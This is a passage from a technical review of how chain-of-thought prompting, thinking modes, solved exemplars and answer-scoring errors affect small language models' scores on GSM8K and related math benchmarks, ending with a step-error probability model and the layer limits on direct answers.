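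A model with a low direct score may still be able to solve the problems. He et al. kept the direct prompt but, at the first token of the response, increased the activity of a few internal components linked to reasoning. Gemma 3 4B then wrote 243 tokens on average instead of 6, and its score rose from 8.4% to 74.0%. With the same kind of change, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.3% with responses of 83 tokens, about a third of the usual CoT length. So the instruction to answer directly had kept these models from writing steps they were able to write, and fairly short steps brought most of the benefit.

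### Thinking mode on and off

Developers have trained some recent models to write a passage of reasoning, set off by special markers, before the reply, whether or not the prompt asks for it. In Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, a short command in the prompt turns this thinking mode on or off. He et al. turned it off for direct answers and on for CoT. The gaps between direct answers and CoT for these two models therefore combine the effects of thinking mode and the instruction to go step by step.

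Qwen3-4B's CoT score of 61.1% is suspiciously low, since Qwen3-0.6B scored almost the same with about a seventh as many parameters. The likely cause is a limit on response length. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B's CoT responses averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which is hard to explain unless nearly all of them hit a limit of about 512. Its GSM8K responses averaged 421 tokens, so many of those were probably cut off before reaching an answer too. The direct score may also be too high, because the direct responses averaged 32 tokens, enough for a calculation or two. Both problems would make the measured gain of 27 points smaller than the real one.

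The GPQA results show how a length limit can reverse a conclusion. With CoT, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 32.8% to 18.8%, and He and colleagues concluded that written reasoning offers little on this benchmark. But guessing among GPQA's four options should give about 25%, so many responses probably contained no answer, as with AQuA in 2022. He and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the reasoning of a much larger model, and allowed it responses of thousands of tokens. Its GPQA score rose from 34.3% to 42.9% with CoT. The test set is small enough that this rise could be due to chance, but the score did not fall as Qwen3-4B's did.

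On GSM8K, the distilled model scored 36.8% with the direct prompt and 77.4% with the chain-of-thought prompt. Its responses to the direct prompt averaged 66 tokens, so this direct score, too, probably reflects some written working.

Other thinking models have no setting that turns thinking off. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested two later versions of Qwen3-4B, Instruct and Thinking, on 500 GSM8K questions. The prompt told both to output a single line with the number in a box, and to leave out all reasoning and equations. Instruct mostly complied, averaging 24 tokens, but Thinking averaged 575. For Thinking, comparing this prompt with a CoT prompt would therefore mean comparing two amounts of written working.

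To get direct answers from Thinking, Singh and colleagues started its reply with a brief fake thought saying that the thinking was over, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning passage. Half of the model's responses were then no longer than 6 tokens. These response lengths are more useful than the paper's accuracy figures, which give both models only 40% on GSM8K with CoT. That is far below what other tests find even for Qwen3-0.6B, and too low for the small sample of 50 questions to explain, so something probably went wrong in the setup or the scoring.

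### Models trained to answer directly

Instruction-tuned models rarely get practice at solving a multi-step problem in one go, so a direct prompt may be unfamiliar to them. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) largely removed this concern by training a separate copy of each base model, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B, for each style of answer, including one that gives only the final number. The problems came from GSM8K's training set. For most styles, a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers discarded any with a wrong final answer. Each copy was trained on between 6,200 and 7,500 examples of its style.

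These are some of their 14 styles, with scores on the GSM8K test set:

| What the model learned to write | Average tokens | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 9 | 3.56% | 14.94% |
| One compact equation, then the answer | 43 | 8.95% | 44.58% |
| One or two sentences of working | 94 | 18.04% | 58.98% |
| Working of any length | 222 | 20.40% | 67.48% |
| Working with repeated checks | 547 | 22.60% | 67.63% |
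| A Python program, which a computer then runs | 189 | 20.24% | 62.77% |
| Eight irrelevant attempts, then short working | 879 | 2.43% | 22.97% |

After training on thousands of examples that gave the answer immediately, Gemma 3 4B solved only 15% of the test questions. The instruction-tuned version solved 8.4% with a direct prompt, so this training may help a little, but most of the gap between direct answers and written working remains. Adding a filler sentence before the answer raised the 4B score only to 16.45%.

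Length alone doesn't explain the benefit of written working. The longest responses in the table have irrelevant attempts, in which the model works through steps from other problems and rejects each attempt before starting on the right one. These attempts cut the 4B model's score from 59% to 23%, and the 1B model scored no better with them than with direct answers.

The equations did worse than sentences at both sizes, whereas Kim and colleagues had found equations better for small T5 models. The format may explain this. In one example, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the equation is 48 + 48/2. The model never writes down the 24, so it still has to do both calculations before giving the answer.

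The two models can be compared on the three scales, using the style with repeated checks for both:

| Model | Answer only | With working | Points | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.56% | 22.60% | +19.0 | **6.3** | +2.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.94% | 67.63% | **+52.7** | 4.5 | **+2.48** |

The larger model gained nearly three times as many points and also more in log-odds, but the smaller model's score grew by a larger factor. The pattern is the same when working of any length is used. The growth factors are the least certain of these measures, because Gemma 3 1B's direct score comes from only 47 right answers. Sampling error alone could put its growth factor anywhere from about 4.7 to 8.6.

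Prasad and colleagues wanted to know why some styles work better than others, and their proposed measure is intrinsic dimensionality. Roughly, this is how much of a model has to change before it can do a task. They measured it with a training method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, the trained matrix is

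W = W₀ + BA

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. A small r leaves few numbers to adjust, and a large r leaves many. For each style, the team trained copies with different amounts of room for change and looked for the smallest number of adjustable values, d, that brought accuracy on the training problems up to a fixed threshold:

d_int = min { d : accuracy(d) ≥ τ }

The threshold τ was the same for every style, at 63.0% for the 4B model and 24.3% for the 1B model.

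For the 4B model, working of any length needed about 2 million adjustable values, one or two sentences needed about 4 million, and the compact equation needed 533 million. Giving only the answer needed 5.2 billion. This is more than the model's total number of parameters because, at full size, B and A together hold more numbers than the matrix they correct. Across the 14 styles, those with lower intrinsic dimensionality tended to have higher average scores on GSM8K and five harder variants of it. The rank correlation was 0.93 for the 4B model and 0.75 for the 1B model. For the length of the working, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.24.

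Written working may help because it breaks a problem into small steps that the pretrained model can nearly do already. Without those familiar steps, the model would have to memorise many of the answers. The 1B results are consistent with this explanation. With enough adjustable values, the answer-only model solved 24.3% of the problems it had trained on but only 3.6% of new ones.

The study's scores suggest that direct answering is hard for these models even after plenty of training on it. They don't show how much a prompt would change the models' accuracy, because the study fine-tuned the models.

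### Questions where written working adds little

Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 20 datasets for *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2025). According to Kurtulush's summary, they found that CoT gave large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and did little elsewhere. On MMLU, 95% of the gain came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

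Kurtulush found the same contrast in the models from the GSM8K test. CoT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 68 points on GSM8K and by about the same on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 4.6 points on MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the model scored 90.5% with or without CoT. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.5 points on MMLU and 3.3 on ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush argues that the questions in these two tests need few sequential steps, but adds that some of them may have been in the models' training data, which would also raise the scores for direct answers.

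Written working doesn't always help with puzzles that involve numbers. Prasad and colleagues repeated their training experiment with Gemma 3 4B on two groups of three tasks. In the first group, the model converted numbers between bases, counted animals' legs and rotated grids of numbers. Working of any length raised its average score from 22.5% to 57.7%. In the second group, it tracked a rotating coloured cube, continued number sequences and counted rectangles, and its average score fell from 61.9% to 44.9%.

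### Prompts that leave out the request for working

The original 2022 comparisons used models that usually answered without written working unless the prompt encouraged it. Removing "Let's think step by step" no longer gives a direct-answer condition with recent instruction-tuned models.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, tested LLaDA-8B with three prompts. The first told the model to give only the final answer. The second asked only that the response end with a set phrase containing the answer, and the third added "Let's think step by step" to the second. The team checked whether the responses to 250 GSM8K questions contained reasoning and reported accuracy on 247 of those questions.

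| Prompt | Responses with reasoning | Median tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.0% | 4 | 45.7% |
| Closing phrase only | 96.4% | 277 | 77.7% |
| Step by step and closing phrase | 100.0% | 284 | 72.9% |

CoT raises this model's score by 27 points compared with a prompt that prevents written working. It would appear to lower the score by about 5 points if the second prompt, which doesn't prevent written working, were used as the direct condition.

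LLaDA-8B, however, is a masked diffusion model, which unlike most language models doesn't write from left to right. It starts with a row of blanks, 512 in this test, and fills them in over many rounds. Each round uses the whole row and can fill blanks anywhere in it, so the model can settle the final answer near the end of the response before it has filled in the reasoning above it. On the other 1,069 test questions, Yeom and colleagues found that this happened in 15.9% of responses to the second prompt and 24.5% of responses to the third.

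This probably explains why the step-by-step instruction lowered the score. When the team let the model fill only blanks near the leftmost one, so that it wrote roughly from left to right, the three prompts scored 45.7%, 84.6% and 87.4% on the 247 questions. On the larger set, the second and third prompts scored 82.5% and 83.2%, too close to tell apart. Asking for steps therefore made little difference when the model wrote in order, since it would have written them anyway.

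The exact sizes of these gaps may not hold for ordinary models. LLaDA-8B's direct score is about two to three times as high as Llama 3.1 8B's, possibly because a diffusion model can process the question several times before it finalizes an answer.

The finding that models reason without being asked seems to carry over. Singh and colleagues included a neutral prompt that contained only the question and a standard line telling the model it is a helpful assistant. On StrategyQA, the yes-or-no test, the left-to-right Qwen3-4B Instruct gave a median response of 254 tokens with this prompt, compared with 372 with a CoT prompt and 6 with a direct one. On GSM8K, its responses to the neutral prompt were also closer in length to its CoT responses than to its direct answers.

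A study that reports a "no CoT" score should also report how long those responses were, or how many of them contained working, because the wording of the prompt is not enough to show whether the model wrote out its working.

### Placeholders and missing boxes

Strict direct prompts can instead make the direct score too low. The prompt sweep in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* began with a prompt from earlier research that told the model to output only the final answer in a LaTeX box, with the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. In 43.8% of Qwen3-8B's responses, the box contained "ANSWER" instead of a number.

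Other models rarely did this, but some left out the box because they began to explain their reasoning despite the instruction and reached the 50-token limit before answering. The sweep covered 10,000 questions, about half from GSM8K and half from MATH, so the scores are not comparable with those for GSM8K alone. The last column gives the score after the researchers added one solved example, which asked for 1 + 1 and showed a 2 in the box.

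| Model | Placeholder copied | No box | Score, original prompt | Score, 1 + 1 example added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 2.4% | 19.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 42.6% | 22.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% | 0.4% | 22.1% | 33.7% |

The example can't have taught the models much arithmetic. It mainly showed them what to put in the box. Another prompt supports this, because it contained no solved example but also removed nearly all the format errors. It used different wording, a chat template and a prewritten start to the reply, and the models scored 19.3%, 22.0%, 33.7% and 31.6%, in the same order as the table.

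These failures are a particular risk for direct-answer tests. A strict length limit keeps the model from writing its working, but a model that starts explaining anyway gets no credit. With a CoT prompt and a generous limit, the same model would usually have room to finish, so the format errors would inflate the measured benefit of written reasoning. For Qwen2.5-3B on these questions, the gain from CoT would look 22.5 points larger with the original prompt than with the prompt that includes the example.

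The errors also change which model looks better. Llama 3.2 3B scored 19 points higher than Qwen2.5-3B with the original prompt and 3 points lower with the 1 + 1 example.

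## What solved examples add for small models

The 1 + 1 example helped with direct answers mainly by showing models what to put in the answer box. The examples in a chain-of-thought prompt include the full working, so they could also show a model how to solve the problems. In 2022, such examples raised text-davinci-002's score even though the model wrote out its steps with or without them. With recent small models, much of the apparent benefit disappears once the scoring program extracts the answers correctly, and the examples often lower the score.

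### A scoring error that favoured exemplars

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether exemplars still improve mathematical reasoning in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They used instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and Ministral-8B. They also tested two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B. Each model answered the full GSM8K and MATH test sets with greedy decoding. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a LaTeX box, so the comparison isolates the effect of the exemplars.

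The evaluation software, OpenCompass, took the last number in a GSM8K response as the answer, so it missed the boxed answer whenever another number came after it. Exemplars that end in "So the answer is 6" encourage the model to stop at its answer, which protects it from this error. Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring script to read the number inside the box. For Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the study, the GSM8K scores were:

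| Qwen2.5-72B | No exemplars, last number | No exemplars, boxed number | Eight exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 91.58% | 95.83% | 95.75% |
| Base | 84.69% | 90.27% | 90.52% |

Nearly all of the apparent benefit of solved examples came from the scoring program. Under its original rule, they appear to add 4.2 points to the tuned model's score and 5.8 to the base model's. With the corrected rule, the tuned model gets one more question right out of 1,319 without them, and the base model gains 0.3 points from them.

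In the study's main comparison, which used Wei's eight exemplars, the correction also raised zero-shot scores substantially and put them above the few-shot scores. That comparison somewhat favours zero-shot prompting, because the researchers rescored only the zero-shot responses. If the old rule also misread a few of the few-shot responses, those scores are a little too low. The researchers corrected the scoring for both kinds of response in their later tests of different exemplars.

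### Exemplars with the content removed

Cheng and colleagues replaced parts of each exemplar with "xxx" to find out which parts matter. One version masked only the question. Another masked the question and the working but kept the closing phrase, "So the answer is ...". A third masked everything.

Scores fell as the researchers masked more of the exemplars. Exemplars reduced to a row of "xxx" and the closing phrase "So the answer is" still gave some benefit, while fully masked ones left the models at about their uncorrected zero-shot level. The closing phrase contains no mathematics, so its benefit almost certainly came from the format. This supports the paper's conclusion that exemplars mainly teach a model how to present its answer.

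The extra benefit of exemplars that kept their working is harder to interpret. Complete working could show the format more clearly, or it could help the model reason. The masking tests can't separate these explanations because they were scored by the old last-number rule, under which better formatting raises the score. Rescoring the masked responses by the number in the box would help, since any remaining difference would be more likely to reflect reasoning.

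Further tests on the 7-, 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 suggest that the content of the exemplars has little effect on these models' accuracy. When the researchers replaced half the tokens in the exemplars, shuffled all the words, or replaced every word, accuracy hardly fell in most cases. Exemplars with solutions written by two much stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, generally worked better than the standard eight, but rarely better than using no exemplars.

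Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore exemplars. Their plots of Qwen2.5-7B's attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one, also show low weights on the exemplars. But their error counts for Llama 3.1 8B show that exemplars do affect what a model writes. Its scores with and without eight exemplars differed by only one question, but it got 92 questions wrong only without exemplars, 91 wrong only with them, and 91 wrong both ways. Adding exemplars therefore changed whether the model was right on 183 questions, or 14% of the test. The exemplars may not have taught the model anything, because even a trivial change of wording can lead greedy decoding to a different solution.

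Those counts give a paired 95% margin of about 2.0 points for this comparison, so a small benefit from exemplars could easily go undetected. Cheng and colleagues saw gains of around 0.2 points from choosing exemplars with many reasoning steps. As they say, those gains are well within the noise.

### Which small models still gain

Results for weaker models varied more. Cheng and colleagues tested prompts with eight solved examples from the benchmark's training set, chosen at random or by one of several selection methods, and used the corrected scoring throughout. The examples clearly raised the scores of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, but Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without any.

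Model size doesn't explain this split, since Qwen2.5-1.5B has about a fifth as many parameters as the two older models that gained. The researchers suggest that recent models learn common patterns of reasoning in training, while weaker and older ones need the exemplars to supply them. This fits the evidence that recent small models were trained on far more word problems than their predecessors. Eight exemplars add little to the thousands of worked solutions already in a model's training data.

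Exemplars might also help a weak model in simpler ways, by stopping it from repeating itself or from stating an answer before it has worked one out. Correcting the extraction rule would not remove either benefit, and neither requires the model to learn a new way of reasoning. Testing scrambled exemplars on the three models that gained, with corrected scoring, would show whether their gains depend on the reasoning in the exemplars.

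The paper's main claim is also partly circular, because Cheng and colleagues call a model strong if its zero-shot CoT score is higher than its few-shot CoT score. By that definition, exemplars can't improve a strong model's score. Defining strength another way, such as by the zero-shot score alone, would make the claim testable. The models with the lowest zero-shot scores should then gain the most from exemplars.

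Each condition was also run only once, and the paper gives no error margins. Even with greedy decoding, another set of questions or exemplars could give a different result. Trying several selection methods guards against one unlucky set of exemplars, but not against an unlucky set of questions.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* compares GSM8K scores for five base models, which might seem to need exemplars more because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. As in the study's other tests, a question counts as solved if any of 20 attempts is right.

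| Base model | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot CoT | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50% | 83.25% | −3.3 |
| Llama 3B | 56.71% | 73.92% | +17.2 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.50% | 93.25% | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65% | 92.95% | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72% | 96.21% | −1.5 |

The paper concludes that solved examples help base models, but they lowered the GSM8K scores of all three Qwen3 models. Llama 3B started lowest and gained most, as the borrowing explanation predicts. However, SmolLM 3B and Qwen3-0.6B had the same zero-shot score, and solved examples raised SmolLM 3B's score but lowered Qwen3-0.6B's, so something besides the starting score must affect the gain.

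### Conflicting results for Llama 3.2 1B

The prediction that weak models gain most does badly in another test. Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, studied whether emotional wording makes arithmetic problems harder for models. As a side experiment, they compared zero-shot and few-shot CoT on 400 GSM8K problems in their original wording. With eight exemplars, the average score of 12 open models fell from 80.9% to 74.9%, and every model scored lower. These are the results for the seven models with up to 8 billion parameters:

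| Model | Zero-shot CoT | Eight exemplars | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.0% | 19.5% | −14.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.0% | 56.8% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2% | 70.5% | −5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.0% | 77.0% | −9.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.2% | 53.5% | −7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 88.2% | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 80.2% | −5.8 |

With 400 problems, the unpaired margins are about 4 to 7 points, and only Llama 3.2 3B's loss is within its margin. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the largest loss whether measured in points, as a ratio or in log-odds.

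Cheng and colleagues also found that Llama 3.2 3B did best without exemplars, but the two studies contradict each other on Llama 3.2 1B. NVIDIA's *Model Information*, a page that reproduces results published by the models' developer, Meta, lists GSM8K scores with eight CoT exemplars of 44.4% for Llama 3.2 1B, 77.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 84.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Meta's score for the 1B model is 25 points higher than Dokme and colleagues' few-shot score and 10 points higher than their zero-shot score. The gaps for the two larger models are only 7 and 4 points. Llama 3.2 1B can evidently score much higher than 19.5% with eight exemplars in the prompt, so something in the *TEMPER* setup probably lowered its score. But Meta's figure doesn't show that exemplars help this model, because there is no zero-shot score from the same setup to compare it with. The model's CoT score in Liu's test was close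 to Meta's figure, which suggests that the *TEMPER* zero-shot score is also low.

The most likely cause of the loss is a difference in the prompts. In the zero-shot version, Dokme and colleagues told the model to solve the problem step by step and write its final answer after four hash signs. Their few-shot version dropped both instructions and relied on the exemplars to convey them. The measured loss therefore combines the effects of adding exemplars and removing instructions. Cheng and colleagues kept the instructions in every prompt, so their study is the fairer test of exemplars.

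A very small model may not pick up the hash-sign format from examples alone. Llama 3.2 1B's results on MultiArith, whose problems are much easier than GSM8K's, also suggest this. Its MultiArith score fell from 60.0% without exemplars to 36.7% with four, so it kept 61% of its original score, compared with 57% on GSM8K. If the exemplars had damaged its reasoning, it should have lost a considerably larger share of its score on the harder problems. Similar proportional losses would be expected if the scoring program couldn't read about two in five responses, regardless of difficulty. The published scores alone can't confirm this explanation.

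### The same solutions scored in two ways

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* how much a format failure can distort the effect of exemplars. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mathstral-7B, a model that Mistral AI tuned for mathematics. The exemplars were random problems from GSM8K's training set with their human-written solutions, which end in four hash signs and the answer. The researchers averaged each result over ten runs with different random seeds, so the scores depend much less on which exemplars were drawn.

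They then extracted the answers from the same solutions in two ways. One was a rule that looked for the hash signs and the number after them. The other was a second prompt that asked the model to return only its final answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, with no written instruction about the answer format, the results were:

| Exemplars | Unreadable by the rule | Score by the rule | Score by the second prompt |
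|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 39.9% | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 16.1% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 4.6% | 81.1% | 84.5% |

Going from 1 exemplar to 16 raises Qwen's score by 78 points under the rule but lowers it by 2.4 points under the second prompt. Qwen could already solve most of the problems with 1 exemplar, and the additional exemplars taught it to write hash signs. Llama 3.1 8B's score similarly rose from 10.6% to 78.8% under the rule but only from 78.0% to 79.3% under the second prompt.

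Pushkin and colleagues also tested the models without solved examples, once with only the question and once with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the reply. The last column gives each model's best score with solved examples from GSM8K, under any combination of instruction, number of examples and extraction method.

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Best with GSM8K exemplars |
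|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Mathstral scored almost 10 points lower with eight exemplars than with the bare question. Answer extraction can't explain the drop, because fewer than 1% of the model's answers with exemplars were unreadable by either method. The developer's few-shot score for Mathstral, 77.1%, is also well below the model's score with the question alone.

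The loss for Qwen is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper's discussion gives Qwen's best score with GSM8K exemplars as 83.4%, 5.2 points below its score with the bare question, but this is the best score only with rule-based extraction. With the second prompt and four exemplars, Qwen scored 87.6%, 1 point below the bare question.

Llama 3.1 8B gained 13 points from exemplars compared with the bare question. An example in the paper suggests why. The models had to work out how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks after someone spills a litre of one of them. Mathstral worked through the steps and correctly answered 15 litres. Llama first answered 16 litres, reached 15 in its working, and then went back to 16. Exemplars that show the working first discourage answering before working, but so does asking for steps. "Let's think step by step" raised Llama's score slightly more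 than any set of GSM8K exemplars did. Whether Llama appears to need exemplars therefore depends on which zero-shot prompt the researcher compares them with.

### How short exemplars can shorten a model's working

A language model tends to match the length and style of the solutions in its prompt. Wei's exemplars are short, and a recent instruction-tuned model usually writes longer solutions on its own. For the baker problem, it might write 6 × 12 = 72, then 72 − 42 = 30, then 30 ÷ 3 = 10, then 30 − 10 = 20. After eight short exemplars, the same model might write only (6 × 12 − 42) × 2/3 = 20, losing some of the benefit of written working because it doesn't record the intermediate results.

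Dokme and colleagues similarly suggest that simple exemplars probably constrain how a model reasons. Cheng and colleagues noticed that exemplars could push Ministral-8B towards oversimplified solutions. Training experiments by Prasad and colleagues give an idea of how much shorter working can lower scores. Gemma 3 4B scored 8.5 points lower with one or two sentences of working than with working of any length.

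If solved examples lower accuracy by shortening the working, they should do more harm on problems that need more steps. The six small models in the *TEMPER* table, leaving out Llama 3.2 1B, lost an average of 6.7 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MultiArith. This difference fits the explanation, but a model may also get many MultiArith problems right under any prompt because they are easy.

Exemplars can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to length. On a reading-comprehension test from the LSAT, the American law school admission exam, Cheng and colleagues found that exemplars cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 71.75% to 3.72%. That is far below chance, so most responses must have lacked a usable answer. The researchers describe repetitive and illogical output, which was worse in smaller models.

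The clearest evidence that style matters comes from replacing the human-written solutions with the model's own. Pushkin and colleagues had each model solve GSM8K's training problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and drew random exemplars from those. They collected one set by giving the model only the question and another by adding "Let's think step by step". All the few-shot scores below use eight exemplars and the second, answer-extraction prompt.

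| Source of the exemplars | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K's human-written solutions | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Model's own, from the bare question | 83.3% | 89.4% | 75.8% |
| Model's own, from "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |
| No exemplars, "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |

Mathstral scored 10 points higher with its own solutions than with the human-written ones, and Qwen scored 3 points higher. The length of the working may account for some of this, but Pushkin and colleagues did not measure it, and the solutions also differ in wording and layout. Llama did worse with its own solutions to the bare questions than with the human-written ones, probably because some of its solutions gave the answer first, as Llama tends to do. It no longer did worse when its solutions began with "Let's think step by step".

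Even when written in a model's own style, eight worked examples changed its score by only 0.6 points in either direction compared with the same request for steps without examples. Llama gained the most, scoring 84.4% with 16 of its own solutions as examples, 3 points above its zero-shot score.

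## Why small models gain more or less from writing out their working

Writing out the working lowered the GSM8K scores of the small models of 2022 by about 2 points and raised Gemma 3 4B's score by nearly 70. Simple probability explains much of this difference. Working splits a problem into steps that are each easier than the whole, but every step is another chance to make a mistake.

### The step-error model

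Suppose a problem takes n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. It then states a final answer that the scoring program can read with probability e. Its expected score with chain of thought is

e × pⁿ

On four-step problems where every answer is readable (e = 1), a model that gets each step right 95% of the time (p = 0.95) scores about 81%. The score falls to 41% at p = 0.8 and 6% at p = 0.5. If the model with p = 0.5 gives a readable answer only 40% of the time (e = 0.4), its score drops to 2.5%. It would do better answering directly if it could score 4% that way, which is roughly what the small models of 2022 scored on GSM8K.

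Written working pays off when e × pⁿ is greater than the direct score d, or

p > (d / e)^(1/n)

If a model answers 4% of four-step problems correctly without working (d = 4%, n = 4), writing out the steps improves its score only if its chance of getting each step right, p, is above 0.45. If only 40% of its written answers are readable, p must be above 0.56. On a one-step problem, the written step is the same calculation as the direct answer, so writing it out can gain little, while unreadable answers lower the score. That could explain GPT 6.7B's large loss on the one-step problems of SingleOp.

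Under this formula, scores are also very sensitive to p. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the four-step score from 41% to 66%, so a moderate improvement in single steps can look as if a new ability has suddenly appeared.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same product, without the factor e, by assuming that steps fail independently and that the answer is right only if every step is. The formula doesn't require independence, however. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) multiplies the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, which is always valid. The product is pⁿ if that chance is p at every step. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which uses the same formula for puzzles, warns that real error rates may rise and that errors may be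 correlated.

The assumption also fails for benchmark scores, which average over questions of different difficulty. Suppose a model never fails a step on half of the questions and has p = 0.6 on the other half. Its average p is 0.8, for which the formula predicts a score of 41% on four-step questions, but it would score 56%. Scores on a mixed benchmark should therefore fall more slowly with the number of steps than the formula predicts from the average p.

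Some models fail much more abruptly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o Mini solved every algebra problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five or more. The test seems to have used only a handful of problems at each length, so the real drop may be less sharp, but a constant p would still be unlikely to produce these results.

The formula also leaves out self-correction. This omission seems harmless for ordinary step-by-step procedures. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) lengthened arithmetic procedures from 5 steps to 95, and accuracy fell by about 43 points on average. Models almost never corrected a wrong first answer, so counting later corrections changed accuracy by only 0.03 points. Models that write long passages of reasoning do go back and check their work. *OMEGA* (2025) found that this helps them significantly but doesn't stop errors from building up. Some models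 reached the right answer early, kept checking, and then abandoned it.

### What a direct answer has to fit in

The formula describes only the CoT score. The direct score depends on how much a model can calculate before it writes the first token of its answer.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so a calculation that needs an earlier result has to happen in a higher layer. To answer directly, a model has to complete every step of the problem in one pass through the layers. Writing out the working removes that limit because each written result becomes part of the text. After a model has written "72" in the baker problem, it can use that number to start the subtraction from the bottom layer.

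Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, traced a single step through the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. They copied the internal state of one layer from a run on one problem into a run on another, then checked which answers became more likely. The model identifies the operation a problem calls for at around layers 13 and 14. When they copied layer 14 from a 5 + 3 problem into a run on 11 − 7, the model shifted towards 18, which is 11 + 7, so the copied state had carried over the addition but not the numbers. The model brings in the numbers in layers 15 and 16 and starts the calculation at about layer 18.

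One operation therefore takes Llama 3 8B more than halfway up the stack. It scored only 16.5% on short problems with two operations.

A model with fewer layers should be able to do even fewer steps of a calculation without writing them out. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, and it solved almost nothing in Liu's test when it didn't write out its working. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 2B did no better with 26 layers, while Qwen2.5-1.5B scored several times as high with 28.

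Direct answers also have a theoretical limit, which *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reviews. A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input gets. Tracking objects through a long series of swaps is thought to lie outside this class. A transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can solve problems outside it. The theory concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't settle whether a particular model can do four steps of a GSM8K problem without writing them out.

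If the number of layers is what limits direct answers, written working should help more with calculating than with understanding the question. Cheng, Cao and colleagues tested this by splitting GSM8K problems into parts. In one problem, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. The model had to give the amount, or evaluate 12 × (50/60), or write that expression without evaluating it, or write the expression for a version with letters in place of numbers. These are the gains from CoT, in percentage points:

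| Task | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the original problem | +64.8 | +68.5 |
| Evaluate a given expression | +64.8 | +60.5 |
| Write the expression, with numbers | +15.8 | +21.6 |
| Write the expression, with letters | +11.0 | +13.2 |

Even without CoT, Llama wrote a correct expression in letters for 45.7% of the problems. It could often set up a problem whose answer it couldn't calculate. The comparison slightly favors writing expressions, because an expression is several tokens long and the model runs through its layers again for each token. On SVAMP, where the expressions have a single operation, even the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models calculated well without writing out their working.

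The result also helps explain why so few of LaMDA 137B's wrong GSM8K solutions in 2022 failed only because of a miscalculation. Those solutions included written working, which made the calculations easier but did not correct misunderstandings.

The two parts of the argument together predict that the gain should rise and then fall as models improve. Here are three invented models on four-step problems:

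| Model | Direct | p | e | CoT | Points | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
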